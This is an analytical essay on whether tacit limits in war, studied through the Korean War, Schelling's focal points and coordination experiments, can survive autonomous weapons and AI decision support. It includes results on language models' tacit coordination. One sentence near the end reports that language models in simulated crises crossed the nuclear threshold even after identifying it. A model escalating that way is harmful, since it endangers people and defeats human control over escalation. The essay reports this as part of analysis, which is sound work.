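# Can tacit limits on conflict survive autonomous and AI-enabled weapons?

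## What a tacit limit on war is

Armies at war often hold back from using a weapon or attacking a target when they could. A tacit limit is a restraint that both sides keep, and expect each other to keep, without a binding agreement. American strategists began to study such limits closely in the 1950s, after the Korean War, in which the United States and China fought each other for more than two and a half years while each left important targets alone. Interest in these limits has returned because armies now have weapons that choose targets on their own and software that advises commanders. The limits in Korea depended on people, including pilots under orders to turn back at a river and generals who worried about what the enemy might do next.

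North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. A United Nations force under American command drove the invaders back and by autumn was nearing the Yalu River, the border with China. China then sent in its own army. The fighting ended with an armistice in July 1953, with the front not far from where the war had begun. Nobody in Washington had prepared for a war like this. Matthew Ridgway, a senior general at the Pentagon when the war broke out, later recalled that the idea of limited warfare had never come up there.

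### What each side left alone in Korea

The economist Thomas Schelling drew up the standard list of tacit limits in the Korean War in *Arms and Influence* (1966). American bombers stayed on the Korean side of the Yalu and did not attack anywhere in China, and the United States used no nuclear weapons. The Chinese and North Koreans did not attack American ships on the open sea, though guns on the shore fired at them. They also did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb South Korea, not even Pusan, the port on which the American supply line depended.

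Schelling called the war "all out" within those bounds, and compared its density of fire and troops with the campaigns of both world wars. In a limited war, at least one side refrains from using some means, hitting some targets or fighting in some territory, though it could, and the slaughter can still be enormous. A war can also be limited for one party only. The political scientist Robert Osgood pointed out in his encyclopedia article *Limited War* that the Korean War was close to total for the two Korean governments, each fighting for its existence.

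Many Americans at the time saw only the limits on their own side. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, complained that Washington would not let him bomb China. President Truman dismissed him in April 1951, and the Senate held closed hearings. *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*, by the historian H. W. Brands in Smithsonian magazine, examines the testimony that censors had cut. Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the senators that Chinese aircraft had not attacked the front-line troops, the ports, the bases in Japan or the fleet. "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves," he said. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, said that American planes were parked wing-tip to wing-tip on the few airfields with long enough runways, and that American transport could move at any time, while Chinese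 transport could move only at night.

Joe Collins, the army chief of staff, came closest to describing how such a limit works. When MacArthur first asked to bomb across the Yalu, an American corps was cut off from the rest of the army and had to leave by sea from Hungnam. Collins feared that a raid into China would "release the Russian planes", and possibly submarines, against the evacuation. He held back from bombing China because he expected the enemy, in return, to keep holding back those forces.

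This evidence should be discounted somewhat, because the chiefs were defending a policy against a popular general. The Diplomat's *Why the Korean War Remained Limited* (2016) raises the possibility that they exaggerated the forces China and the Soviet Union could have committed. Some of the Chinese restraint that Bradley described as a rule also seems to have come from inability. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), the Chinese air force hoped in the spring of 1951 to win enough control of the air to send bombers in support of Chinese troops, but its pilots were still too inexperienced to pose much of a threat to the American escort fighters.

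The American refusal to bomb China is a weak example for a similar reason. Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, told the same senators that Korea was already taking 80 to 85 percent of American tactical air strength, and that four times the force then in Korea would be "a drop in the bucket" over China. There was also a political reason. Bellamy (2012), in *Sanctuary in the Korean War*, traces the ban on operations north of the Yalu to the wish to avoid a war with the Soviet Union in Europe.

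Nuclear weapons in the Korean War are the clearest case of weapons withheld by choice. The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs in June 1950, as Dingman notes in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1988). It could also have decided to use them. Rosemary Foot finds in *The Wrong War* that the Eisenhower administration came close to using them on China in the spring of 1953.

### The air war that both governments hid

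From November 1950 Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea. Moscow had sent fighter divisions to airfields on the Chinese side of the Yalu to protect the bridges, a power station and the industry of north-east China. According to a Soviet Air Forces report (1953), the corps that did the fighting at first operated within an area bounded by the river and the coastline, and later also covered North Korean supply lines to a depth of 75 kilometres. By its own count the corps flew more than 60,000 combat sorties, shot down 1,097 aircraft and lost 319 of its own and 110 pilots. The US Air Force acknowledged only 139 losses in air combat, so the Soviet claims are not a reliable count of aircraft shot down, but they do give a sense of the scale of the fighting.

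The Soviet commanders tried to hide all this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the planes carried North Korean markings and the pilots wore North Korean uniforms. The pilots had orders to speak Korean on the radio, which hardly any of them knew, so they carried a list of common messages spelled out in Cyrillic. This was unworkable in a dogfight, and the rules on disguise loosened. The rules on geography lasted longer. Soviet pilots had to stay over communist-held territory and away from the Yellow Sea, where the other side might capture them. Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh, shot down in May 1951, landed in enemy-held territory and killed himself with his pistol. The commanders took these precautions because Stalin feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack.

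The Americans knew about the Soviet involvement anyway. In a July 1952 review, which the political scientist Austin Carson quotes in *Secret Wars*, US intelligence estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel were physically involved and described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the USSR. Later estimates range from 40,000 to 70,000. Both governments kept officially silent about it during the war and for decades afterward.

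Carson argues that two things can make a small war grow against the wishes of the leaders fighting it. The public at home, or the hawks among it, may demand retaliation for an open provocation, and each government may wrongly assume that the other has stopped caring about limits. Secrecy helps with both. If Soviet pilots fly under North Korean markings, no American president has to answer to voters for doing nothing about them. American intelligence can also see the trouble Moscow takes over the disguise, which is a sign that Moscow wants the war kept small. By staying silent, the American government signals that it wants the same. Carson calls the Soviet move covert intervention and the American response collusion, meaning tacit cooperation that nobody met to arrange. He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's picture of social life as theatre, with a frontstage that the public sees and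 a backstage where the rivals see each other. In an E-International Relations interview, *Austin Carson* (2019), he adds that a government which exposes a breach of a well-known limit signals to its enemy that it does not care much about the limit.

Governments may also have stayed silent to protect their intelligence sources, which was the stated reason for many of the cuts in the 1951 testimony. But a year into the air war, American officials were still publicly identifying the enemy fliers as Chinese, although American pilots heard Russian on the radio every day. Vandenberg also announced that China had become one of the world's major air powers (Washington Times, 2003). This was not exactly a lie, since China had by then acquired more than a thousand combat aircraft, but it left out that Soviet pilots were flying many of the MiGs. Such misdirection fits Carson's account better than it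 fits the protection of sources.

Other scholars have questioned parts of the theory. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), John Schuessler asks why leaders should have such trouble controlling escalation if a big war is as bad for everybody as Carson assumes. Escalation here means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that one or both sides regard as significant. Schuessler suspects that the powers hid these wars largely because the stakes were middling and they could accept losing. He would not expect the same behaviour in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Dan Reiter observes that secrecy also limits the size of an intervention. China needed a huge army to save North Korea and so could not hide it, though it did call the soldiers "volunteers". Carson himself concedes a moral hazard, since a government that trusts its rival to stay quiet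 may be more willing to intervene.

Even with those objections, the episode changes what we should think the limit was. Osgood wrote in the 1960s that no war since 1945 had directly involved the United States and the Soviet Union at the same time. Schelling wrote that some people thought no war could stay limited once American and Soviet troops fought each other. But American and Soviet airmen had already done so years earlier. The limit that held was on open, acknowledged combat between the two powers, and Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), describes the secrecy as a way to make limits last even while the adversaries exceed them. Lineer, writing from the military side in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (1993), similarly concludes that the war widened the rules to allow superpower combat that both governments could deny.

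That kind of deniability is harder to maintain now. Winter-Levy (2019), reviewing Carson in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, points to commercial satellite images, smartphones, social media, and groups of amateur investigators such as Bellingcat, which identified Russian agents with little help from any government. He thinks Carson gives these changes too little attention. If outsiders can publish evidence of a violation within hours, two governments that would both prefer to ignore it may no longer be able to.

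### Treaty, law, taboo and shortage

A weapon can go unused for reasons unrelated to a tacit limit, and the two cases look the same to an outside observer. Asking what would end the restraint distinguishes them.

A tacit limit on war lasts while each side believes the other is keeping it, and a single breach, or something that looks like one, may end it. Restraint caused by a shortage, by contrast, ends when the factory delivers. A treaty sets out its terms in words beforehand, and a party can denounce it or let it lapse. The laws of war overlap with treaties but extend beyond them, and most of the modern rules that protect prisoners and civilians bind an army even when its enemy breaks them. A moral taboo is not conditional in the way a tacit limit is, because people recoil from the act itself and would do so even against an enemy who could not hit back.

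Real restraints on war usually combine formal agreement with tacit restraint. Schelling's example is poison gas in the Second World War. The European belligerents had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed it, but Schelling denies that the signature explains why they refrained. The protocol gave them a ready-made rule, and the threat of gas in return gave them the reason to keep it. He explains the treatment of prisoners in the same way. Some of the governments that largely followed the Geneva rules had few moral scruples, but they feared retaliation against their own soldiers in enemy camps.

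The United States also had several reasons for not using nuclear weapons in Korea. Officials feared a wider war with the Soviet Union, which by then had the bomb. Another reason was closer to revulsion. Schelling thought that even people who regard the line between nuclear and conventional explosives as sentimental would catch their breath when the first nuclear one went off in anger. Later writers call this revulsion the nuclear taboo, and in a 2008 preface to his book Schelling called it "an asset to be treasured".

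These sources of restraint should be distinguished because a new weapon does not affect them all equally. A cheap drone can quickly end a shortage without changing the law. An autonomous weapon feels no revulsion, even if its makers do. The distinction also helps avoid mistaking other kinds of restraint for agreement. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* (2021), a critical chapter in the military history *War's Logic*, warns that a tacit agreement can break without notice or may never have existed. For example, Chinese bombers stayed at home in 1951, but an American general who took their absence for a promise would have been relying on the inexperience of Chinese pilots.

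### The writers who took up the question after Korea

The literature on limited war grew out of the Korean War and disagreement with the policy that followed it. The Eisenhower administration wanted to avoid another such war and proposed to deter even local attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. Critics thought the threat was hard to believe as a response to small attacks and would be suicidal to carry out.

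In a 1957 book, Osgood asked how the United States could keep force tied to limited political aims when its habit was to fight for total victory or not at all. Bernard Brodie, one of the first strategists to write about the atomic bomb, saw no political purpose that an unlimited war would serve once both sides had hydrogen bombs, so the problem was how to fight a limited one. Also in 1957, Henry Kissinger asked whether the United States could use nuclear weapons in a war that stayed limited. He answered that it could, but within a few years he had shifted towards conventional forces. In 1963, Morton Halperin asked how local wars get bigger, and distinguished slow expansion from a sudden explosion into general war.

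In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn arranged conflict on an escalation ladder of 44 rungs, from a diplomatic crisis at the bottom to "spasm" war at the top, in which each side fires whatever it has. Six thresholds divide the rungs. One is the first use of nuclear weapons, the best-known example of a firebreak, which is a gap between two levels of conflict clear enough that crossing it is a distinct decision. More than half of the rungs lie above that threshold, so Kahn evidently thought there was much left to decide after the first nuclear explosion.

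In a 1957 article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, and later in his books, Schelling asked how enemies who cannot or will not negotiate settle on the same limit. He answered that they settle on whatever each expects the other to find obvious, such as a river or a complete ban on one kind of weapon.

They never agreed on whether nuclear war could be limited, and neither did governments. Osgood records that the Kennedy administration planned for the option of nuclear strikes on military targets only, holding back the weapons that could destroy Soviet cities to induce Moscow to spare American ones. Soviet spokesmen replied that no such war could stay limited, and America's European allies, on whose land it would probably start, were sceptical too. The main disagreement was over whether there is any stopping place once the first weapon has gone off. Schelling gave the pessimists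 their best argument. Anyone can recognise a rule of "no nuclears", but a rule that allows ten gives no clear reason to stop there rather than at eleven or a hundred. Yet he did not join them. He took seriously the proposal to spare cities in a major war, and suspected that much of the hopelessness came from the speed people expected. If cities were destroyed at a rate of one a week or even one an hour, he argued, no leader would set the war to "automatic" and walk away, because there would still be people to save and an enemy to bargain with. Two nuclear-armed sides have never fought a nuclear war, so none of this has been tested.

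Soldiers also objected to tacit limits, because a limit may require a commander to hold back just as he is starting to win. According to the chapter in *War's Logic*, most American commanders would have found the idea ridiculous, as MacArthur did.

### The technologies, and what a limit needs

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not be sophisticated. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on would qualify. AI decision support is software that proposes targets or courses of action, which a person then approves or rejects. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can reason, advise and act through written output. A staff officer can ask it what an enemy's move means or how to respond.

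In a war like Korea, an autonomous weapon would take the place of the pilot at the Yalu. Decision-support software would draw up the target list, and someone would have to have told it that the airfields across the river were off limits. Military chiefs might consult a language model when trying to guess, as Collins and the other chiefs did, what would bring the Russian planes into the war.

For a tacit limit to last at any of these points, it needs a line that both sides can recognise, such as the Yalu River, which was on everybody's map. Crossing the line must also leave the side that does it worse off, and in Korea each side could see what the other was holding in reserve.

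Governments also need control over their own forces, and this was the weakest part of the American position. Truman complained partly that MacArthur's public statements left allies and enemies unsure what American policy was and who made it. An opponent who cannot tell whether the general or the president will decide about the bombing has little reason to rely on a limit.

Last, each side needs some way to tell a violation from an accident. At the end of August 1950, before China entered the Korean War, the American delegate told the UN Security Council that an American fighter might have strafed an airstrip in Manchuria by mistake, about five miles over the border. China was already complaining of violations of its territory, according to a press report of the time, *U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake, May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield*. About five weeks later, American aircraft attacked an airfield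 in Soviet Siberia. Neither incident set off a war. Schelling could find no incident that had provoked China's entry that autumn; the Chinese were trying to stop the American army from conquering all of Korea.

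## How a line becomes one that both sides expect

An obvious line such as the Yalu can limit a war only if both sides come to expect the same thing of each other. The best-known account of how such expectations form is in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter that began as his 1957 article on limited war. The chapter's first example is a couple who lose each other in a department store.

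### Meeting without an appointment

The husband cannot work out by logic alone where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on without end. They usually escape this loop by both thinking of a place so obvious, perhaps the lost-and-found counter, that each feels sure the other has thought of it too. Such a place is a focal point, an option that people settle on without talking because each expects the other to find it obvious.

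Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When he asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When he told them to meet somebody in New York without giving a place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The respondents were from New Haven, whose trains arrive at that station, so their choice of place depended partly on where they lived.

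A focal point also has to be the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Experimenters now score such puzzles with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group have chosen the same option. If m_j of n players choose option j, then

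CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten officers each mark the one line, out of four on a map, that they expect the others to mark. If they split 7-1-1-1, the popular line contributes 7 × 6 = 42 and the other three contribute nothing. Dividing by 10 × 9 = 90 gives 0.47. If they split 3-3-2-2, the sum is 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16 and the index is 0.18. Officers choosing blindly would average 0.25. Even with the 7-1-1-1 split, two officers drawn at random are slightly more likely to disagree than to agree.

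The index can mislead when the players belong to two camps. Suppose five of the officers serve in one army and all mark the river, while the other five serve in the enemy's army and all mark a ridge. The index is then 0.44, almost as high as for the 7-1-1-1 split, even though no officer agrees with anyone on the other side. A tacit limit needs agreement between the armies, however much there is within each.

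### From meeting places to battle lines

Unlike enemies, the couple in the shop want the same thing. Schelling therefore changed the puzzles so that the players still won only by matching but preferred different matches. In one, if both players chose heads, player A won three dollars and player B won two, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's chose heads, so most B's chose the option that favoured their partner. In another, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and the player whose letter came first won most. Fourteen of the 16 people with the letter C put themselves last because they could see that the players had no chance of matching on any other order.

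In the puzzle closest to war, two commanders each wanted as much land as possible, but neither wanted a fight. Each drew a line on a map for his troops to occupy, without knowing what the other had drawn. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies clashed. Fourteen of the 22 people playing one side drew their line along the river, and so did 14 of those playing the other. The other 15 players drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them would have avoided a clash.

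These results support Schelling's conclusion that people can coordinate even when their interests differ, but they also show that such differences make coordination less likely. By his counts, two random players in the heads-or-tails game would match about 75 percent of the time with equal prizes but 58 percent with unequal prizes, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Even with a river on the map, a randomly drawn pair of commanders would have clashed more often than not.

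The argument also covers bargaining in which the two sides can talk. When both would rather settle than fail, many settlements are possible, and at almost any of them each side knows that the other could be pushed a little further. Someone who has demanded 60 percent and retreats to 50 can hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. Similarly, troops who fall back to a river can hold there because the river gives both armies a reason to expect a stand. Neither army would have a reason to expect one at an arbitrary field two miles behind the river rather than somewhere else.

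Schelling concluded that in limited war, limits that emerge without full negotiation have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because if they differ only in degree, neither side has a clear place to stop. He also concluded that both sides have to accept the limit that the situation makes obvious, even if it is unfair to one of them or a nuisance to both.

His example was again poison gas in the Second World War. A rule permitting some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The belligerents could have allowed it only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of those rules might have affected the outcome of the war more evenly. But neither side could guess which rule the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have spoiled the chance of any limit at all. Both sides could recognise "no gas" without having to guess.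 The limit on American help to the French in Indochina was just as easy to recognise, because Washington sent equipment but no soldiers.

In an appendix on nuclear weapons, Schelling applied this to a claim common in the 1950s, that a small and accurate nuclear weapon is just another form of artillery. He accepted much of it as a description of what the weapon does, but argued that limits come from shared expectations, and that by then both sides expected nuclear weapons to be different. He proposed a test in which each member of a group writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, as detailed as they like, and they win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that anyone who specified sizes, targets or delivery systems would match few others or none. The increasing variety of nuclear weapons made matching harder, because it filled in the gaps where a line might have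 been drawn.

One side can also create a focal point by proposing it. In one puzzle, a player proposes the letter R just before the referee cuts off communication. Thirteen of 17 people then chose R, including eight of the nine who could have won more with another letter, because it was the only proposal anybody had heard. Similarly, a government might announce a limit that its enemy never accepts but may still fall back on when both sides need one. However, a government may want to deter its rival from starting a war by making it believe that any war would be unlimited, and talk of limits weakens that threat.

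### When each side prefers a different line

Schelling's sample was small and informal. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports controlled versions of the same kind of game. In one (described in a web appendix), each player imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student and had to choose between Chicago skyscrapers. When both players would gain the same amount wherever they met, they often both chose the better-known building, as in earlier work. When each player would gain even slightly more at a different building, the names helped much less and players often failed to choose the same one.

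Crawford and colleagues explain the failures with a "level-k" model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. One player follows a simple impulse, another chooses the best reply to someone who follows that impulse, and a third chooses the best reply to the second. A small difference in payoffs changes the initial impulse, and players who stop at different steps make different choices. No player in the model reaches the point where everyone's expectations agree.

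Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the prizes and found that larger stakes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. With unequal payoffs, players matched about as often as the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts. In that equilibrium, each player randomises in the proportions that leave the other indifferent between the options. For Schelling's game with prizes of three and two dollars, each player would choose his own favourite three times in five. They would then match with probability 2 × (3/5) × (2/5) = 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 they would achieve by tossing coins.

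This is a problem for the theory, because enemies almost never have equal payoffs. A river boundary leaves one side with less land than some other line would, and a ban on one weapon is a greater loss to the side that is better at using it. High stakes, which are common in war, do not seem to help.

The players in these experiments, however, chose only once and without seeing each other's choice, whereas armies watch each other for months. Pilots who turn back at a river every day create a precedent, and Schelling listed precedent among the things that make an option stand out. The laboratory results therefore give most reason to doubt that enemies will find a line in the first hours of a war, when neither side has yet seen how the other behaves. They are much weaker evidence about a line that both sides have already kept for a while.

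### Whether people judge an attack by its means or its effects

If limits attach to kinds of action, then crossing from one kind to another should look like escalation even when the damage is the same. Farrell and Glaser (2018) describe the dispute over whether this applies to cyberattacks. Under American doctrine, as they describe it, the military plans cyber operations together with every other form of force and leans towards judging them by their effects. But if the two sides see cyber and physical attacks as separate categories, a missile fired in answer to a cyberattack may look like a dangerous step up, even if it does no more harm.

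Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this on the American public in an experiment published in 2019. The design, which Schneider (2018) presented in a set of slides, varied the means of an attack separately from its effects. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. A respondent might read about a cyberattack that released fallout, or a nuclear attack with only economic effects, and then say whether the United States should retaliate, for example with air strikes. The experiment found that people were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later article on covert attacks.

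That reluctance limits what a government can credibly threaten. Kreps and Schneider point out that if the United States intends to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, it must make the threat believable despite a hesitant public.

An attack's effects matter as well. Kreps and Das (2017) found that support for air strikes in response to a cyberattack was much higher if the attack had killed Americans than if it had done only economic damage. Atherton's *Ladder Theory Part II* quotes another survey that found "no bright line" between severe and less severe cyberattacks. Its respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, though there was some pressure for harsher replies as severity rose.

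These findings are consistent with each other and roughly match Schelling's theory, which predicts that people recognise differences of kind but have trouble with differences of degree. Among cyberattacks, people's anger rises smoothly with the harm, with no obvious place to set a limit, but it jumps between cyber and conventional attacks.

The surveys record what Americans would support, whereas a focal point depends on what each side expects the other to expect. A Russian or Chinese planner may not share the American intuition that hacking a power station is milder than bombing it, and may not know that Americans have it. A line based on a kind of weapon may also weaken if the weapon's effects become smaller. *Testing the Firebreak*, an article about survey experiments in India and Pakistan, argues that low-yield nuclear weapons undercut norms that rest on how destructive nuclear weapons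 are.

### Signals that the other side misreads

Schelling's critics object that he trusted too much in the enemy's ability to understand. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, President Kennedy read a paper in which Schelling advised that any first use of nuclear weapons should serve "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Destroying the target would be incidental to the message. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, asks how the Soviets would have known that. A country under nuclear attack would find it hard to recognise the attack's purpose and size, and the Soviets might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a general war and fired back with everything they had. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, thought that three American weapons might bring six Soviet ones and then twelve more American ones, until one side stopped signalling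 and sought the advantage of a first strike.

Vietnam was the real test of the idea that force could send a message. According to Gavin, the Johnson administration took up Schelling's belief in measured, graduated bombing through John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense who was Schelling's friend and protégé. The bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965 was meant to change Hanoi's incentives so that it would stop supporting the insurgency in the South, not to defeat the North Vietnamese army. Gavin calls the campaign one of the most tragic military operations in American history.

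How far Schelling was responsible is uncertain. Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, notes that the journalist Fred Kaplan gave him a large role, that a biographer vigorously disputes Kaplan's account, and that Schelling himself denied that his theories had directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. Echevarria is more interested in the theory's assumption that each side will bear only so much pain and would concede rather than bear more. Schelling said later that the Americans had tried to convince the Viet Cong that they could tolerate more pain, "but they weren't rational". Echevarria asks whether there is any bargaining at all if one party does not behave as though it is bargaining.

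The best reply comes from Schelling's 1957 article, where he wrote that a government can show it means to stay out of a ground war by sending no ground troops, but cannot easily send some and convey a convincing limit on how many. He said the same of air power. His theory therefore predicts that an enemy will misread a bombing campaign that grows by degrees. The bombing also differed in purpose from a tacit limit, because it was meant to make Hanoi give up what it was fighting for, while a tacit limit requires each side to keep refraining from something.

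This reply defends the theory of limits better than it defends the theory's author, whose Berlin paper treated the difference between one nuclear weapon, a dozen and a hundred as something Moscow could read as a proposal. That is hard to reconcile with what he had written about differences of degree. Nitze's sequence of three, six and twelve is what the 1957 article would lead one to expect on a scale with no obvious stopping place.

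### Whether machines find the same lines obvious

This account assumes that the people on both sides share some sense of what stands out. A commander may soon rely on a language model for this, for instance by asking it where the enemy will expect the fighting to stop. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from a 2010 experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues questioned around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

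There are 14 questions for each city, and each offers a short list of options, such as five times of the week. The experimenters used three instructions: "pick", where players choose any option; "guess", where they try to name the option a partner has chosen; and "coordinate", where both players win if they choose the same option. The models were asked each question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. The score is the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice averages 1 and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5. The table gives the scores of people and of two model families with no extra prompting, Meta's Llama and Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

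| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models outscore people most clearly in the "pick" condition, where respondents give their own preference without trying to match anyone. People's answers there scatter almost at random, but their scores rise steeply when they have a reason to agree. The models' scores rise much less, so they seem to agree mainly because they are alike, and thinking about a partner adds little.

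Similarity also explains why the result depends on the mix of models. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinate considerably better than a mixed group because their answers vary less. When they pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and OpenAI GPT-oss families, the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". (The paper also reports that people in Nottingham beat each single family on those two tasks, but its own figures for Llama contradict this.) The mixed group better represents a war, since two hostile armies are unlikely to use the same model.

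People did better than the models on some questions. Offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, and the models tended to choose whichever came first on the list. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's answer favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people told to coordinate chose money and scored 4.33. The models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly lower than when they were just picking.

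Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning brought no clear gain and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then fell back on a rule such as taking the first option, which is useless when the order is random. With high effort and a prompt about Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, had won the league that year. The association is clever, but a focal point has to occur to the other player as well. Schelling thought that imagination mattered more than logic in these games and that poets might do better than logicians.

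A prompt about culture did help. When the researchers told a model that it was in Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should take this into account, the mixed group matched or surpassed the human scores in both cities. On the times of the week it reached 4.74, with nearly every answer Saturday night. Advice to choose the most distinctive option, or to look for features such as uniqueness and centrality, had little effect overall. However, the standard prompt had told models that their partner was another language model, so some of the gain from the culture prompt may come from knowing that they had to match a person, rather than from the information about culture.

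Models that score highly with one another would not necessarily match people. When advised to pick the most distinctive option, models scored 2.86 on the question about Florida, nearly the same as the human score of 2.88, but they did so by choosing Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. On the prize question, the same advice led them to choose "win nothing". As in the case of the river and the ridge, each group agrees internally but not with the other.

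Aharon and colleagues measured the effect by mixing human answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. With the "coordinate" prompt, the mixture scored 0.54 lower than human answers alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt narrowed the gap to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

In the Bargaining Table game, two players on a nine-by-nine board each assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Each player would like all the discs, so the game resembles a border dispute more than the Nottingham questions do. The larger GPT-oss model played much like a cooperative partner. When it was paired with recorded human play, the two players together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. Two greedy players would have lost 42 between them.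 Extra reasoning made no difference here either, but the larger model did much better than the smaller one.

The researchers also gave models terrain maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked where each person would be found. Prompts about how people move and which landmarks attract them barely helped overall, but they did help when the hiker had ended up near something prominent, such as a trail junction or a lake. By one classification of those cases, the average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres, which is still a large error.

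The main results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the scores will be out of date. The finding about reasoning may last longer, because the models used the extra reasoning to come up with arguments that no partner would have thought of.

The puzzles test whether two parties who want to coordinate find the same thing obvious, which is one necessary condition for a tacit limit in war. The results give some reason to worry about an army that relies on a model to judge what is obvious while its enemy relies on people or on a different model. They also suggest a danger in staff work. Planners present courses of action as lists, and a model that tends to favor the first item could recommend a stopping place because it was listed first.

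The comparison probably overstates how well people would coordinate in a conflict, though. Two residents of Nottingham share a city, a language and a football club, which is much more than an American and a Chinese general share. None of these experiments paired people from rival countries. They also gave the players a list of options, whereas enemies first have to notice that there is a choice to make.

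Most importantly, players in the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments had nothing to gain by recognising the focal point and choosing something else. But a commander who recognises a river as the expected limit may still gain by crossing it. In simulated crises, language models have crossed the nuclear threshold even after identifying it.

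## How the prospect of retaliation holds a limit, and what speed changes

When commanders don't cross a recognised line, it is usually because they expect that the enemy would then cross it too. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Players who meet only once have no reason to hold back, but players who meet every day may have one, because cheating today can leave them worse off tomorrow.

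### The condition for keeping a limit

Suppose two armies have been sparing each other's ports. If both hold back on a given day, each gets 3 points. If both bomb, each gets 1. If only one bombs, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. The usual letters for these payoffs are R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0.

Points tomorrow are worth less than points today, partly because the war may end first. A discount rate r of 0.1 per day means a payoff loses about a tenth of its value with each day of delay. The victim of a violation takes L days to notice and answer it, a delay called the response lag. Assume that each army follows the simplest policy and spares the ports until the other side bombs one, then, after the lag, bombs ports for the rest of the war.

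An army that keeps the limit collects R a day, worth R/r = 30 points in all. An army that breaks it collects T a day until the answer arrives and P a day after that, which is worth

T(1 − e^(−rL))/r + P·e^(−rL)/r.

Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it when

e^(−rL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is the value today of a point received on the day retaliation arrives. With these payoffs, the right side is 2/4 = 0.5. At r = 0.1, the left side falls to 0.5 after about 6.9 days, so the limit survives any shorter lag. More patient armies, with r = 0.01, could tolerate a lag of 69 days. A more tempting violation shortens the longest tolerable lag. If bombing alone were worth 9 points instead of 5, the right side would be 0.75, and the longest tolerable lag at r = 0.1 would be 2.9 days.

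The victim's payoff S does not appear in the condition, because a violator who cares only about his own points ignores what the victim loses. S matters after the violation, because a victim who gets 0 by holding back and 1 by hitting back has a reason to hit back.

Both armies bombing ports every day is always an equilibrium too, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. So the threat of retaliation can hold a limit in place, but it cannot explain why the armies settled on that limit, or on any. To settle on one, they need something like the focal points described in the last section.

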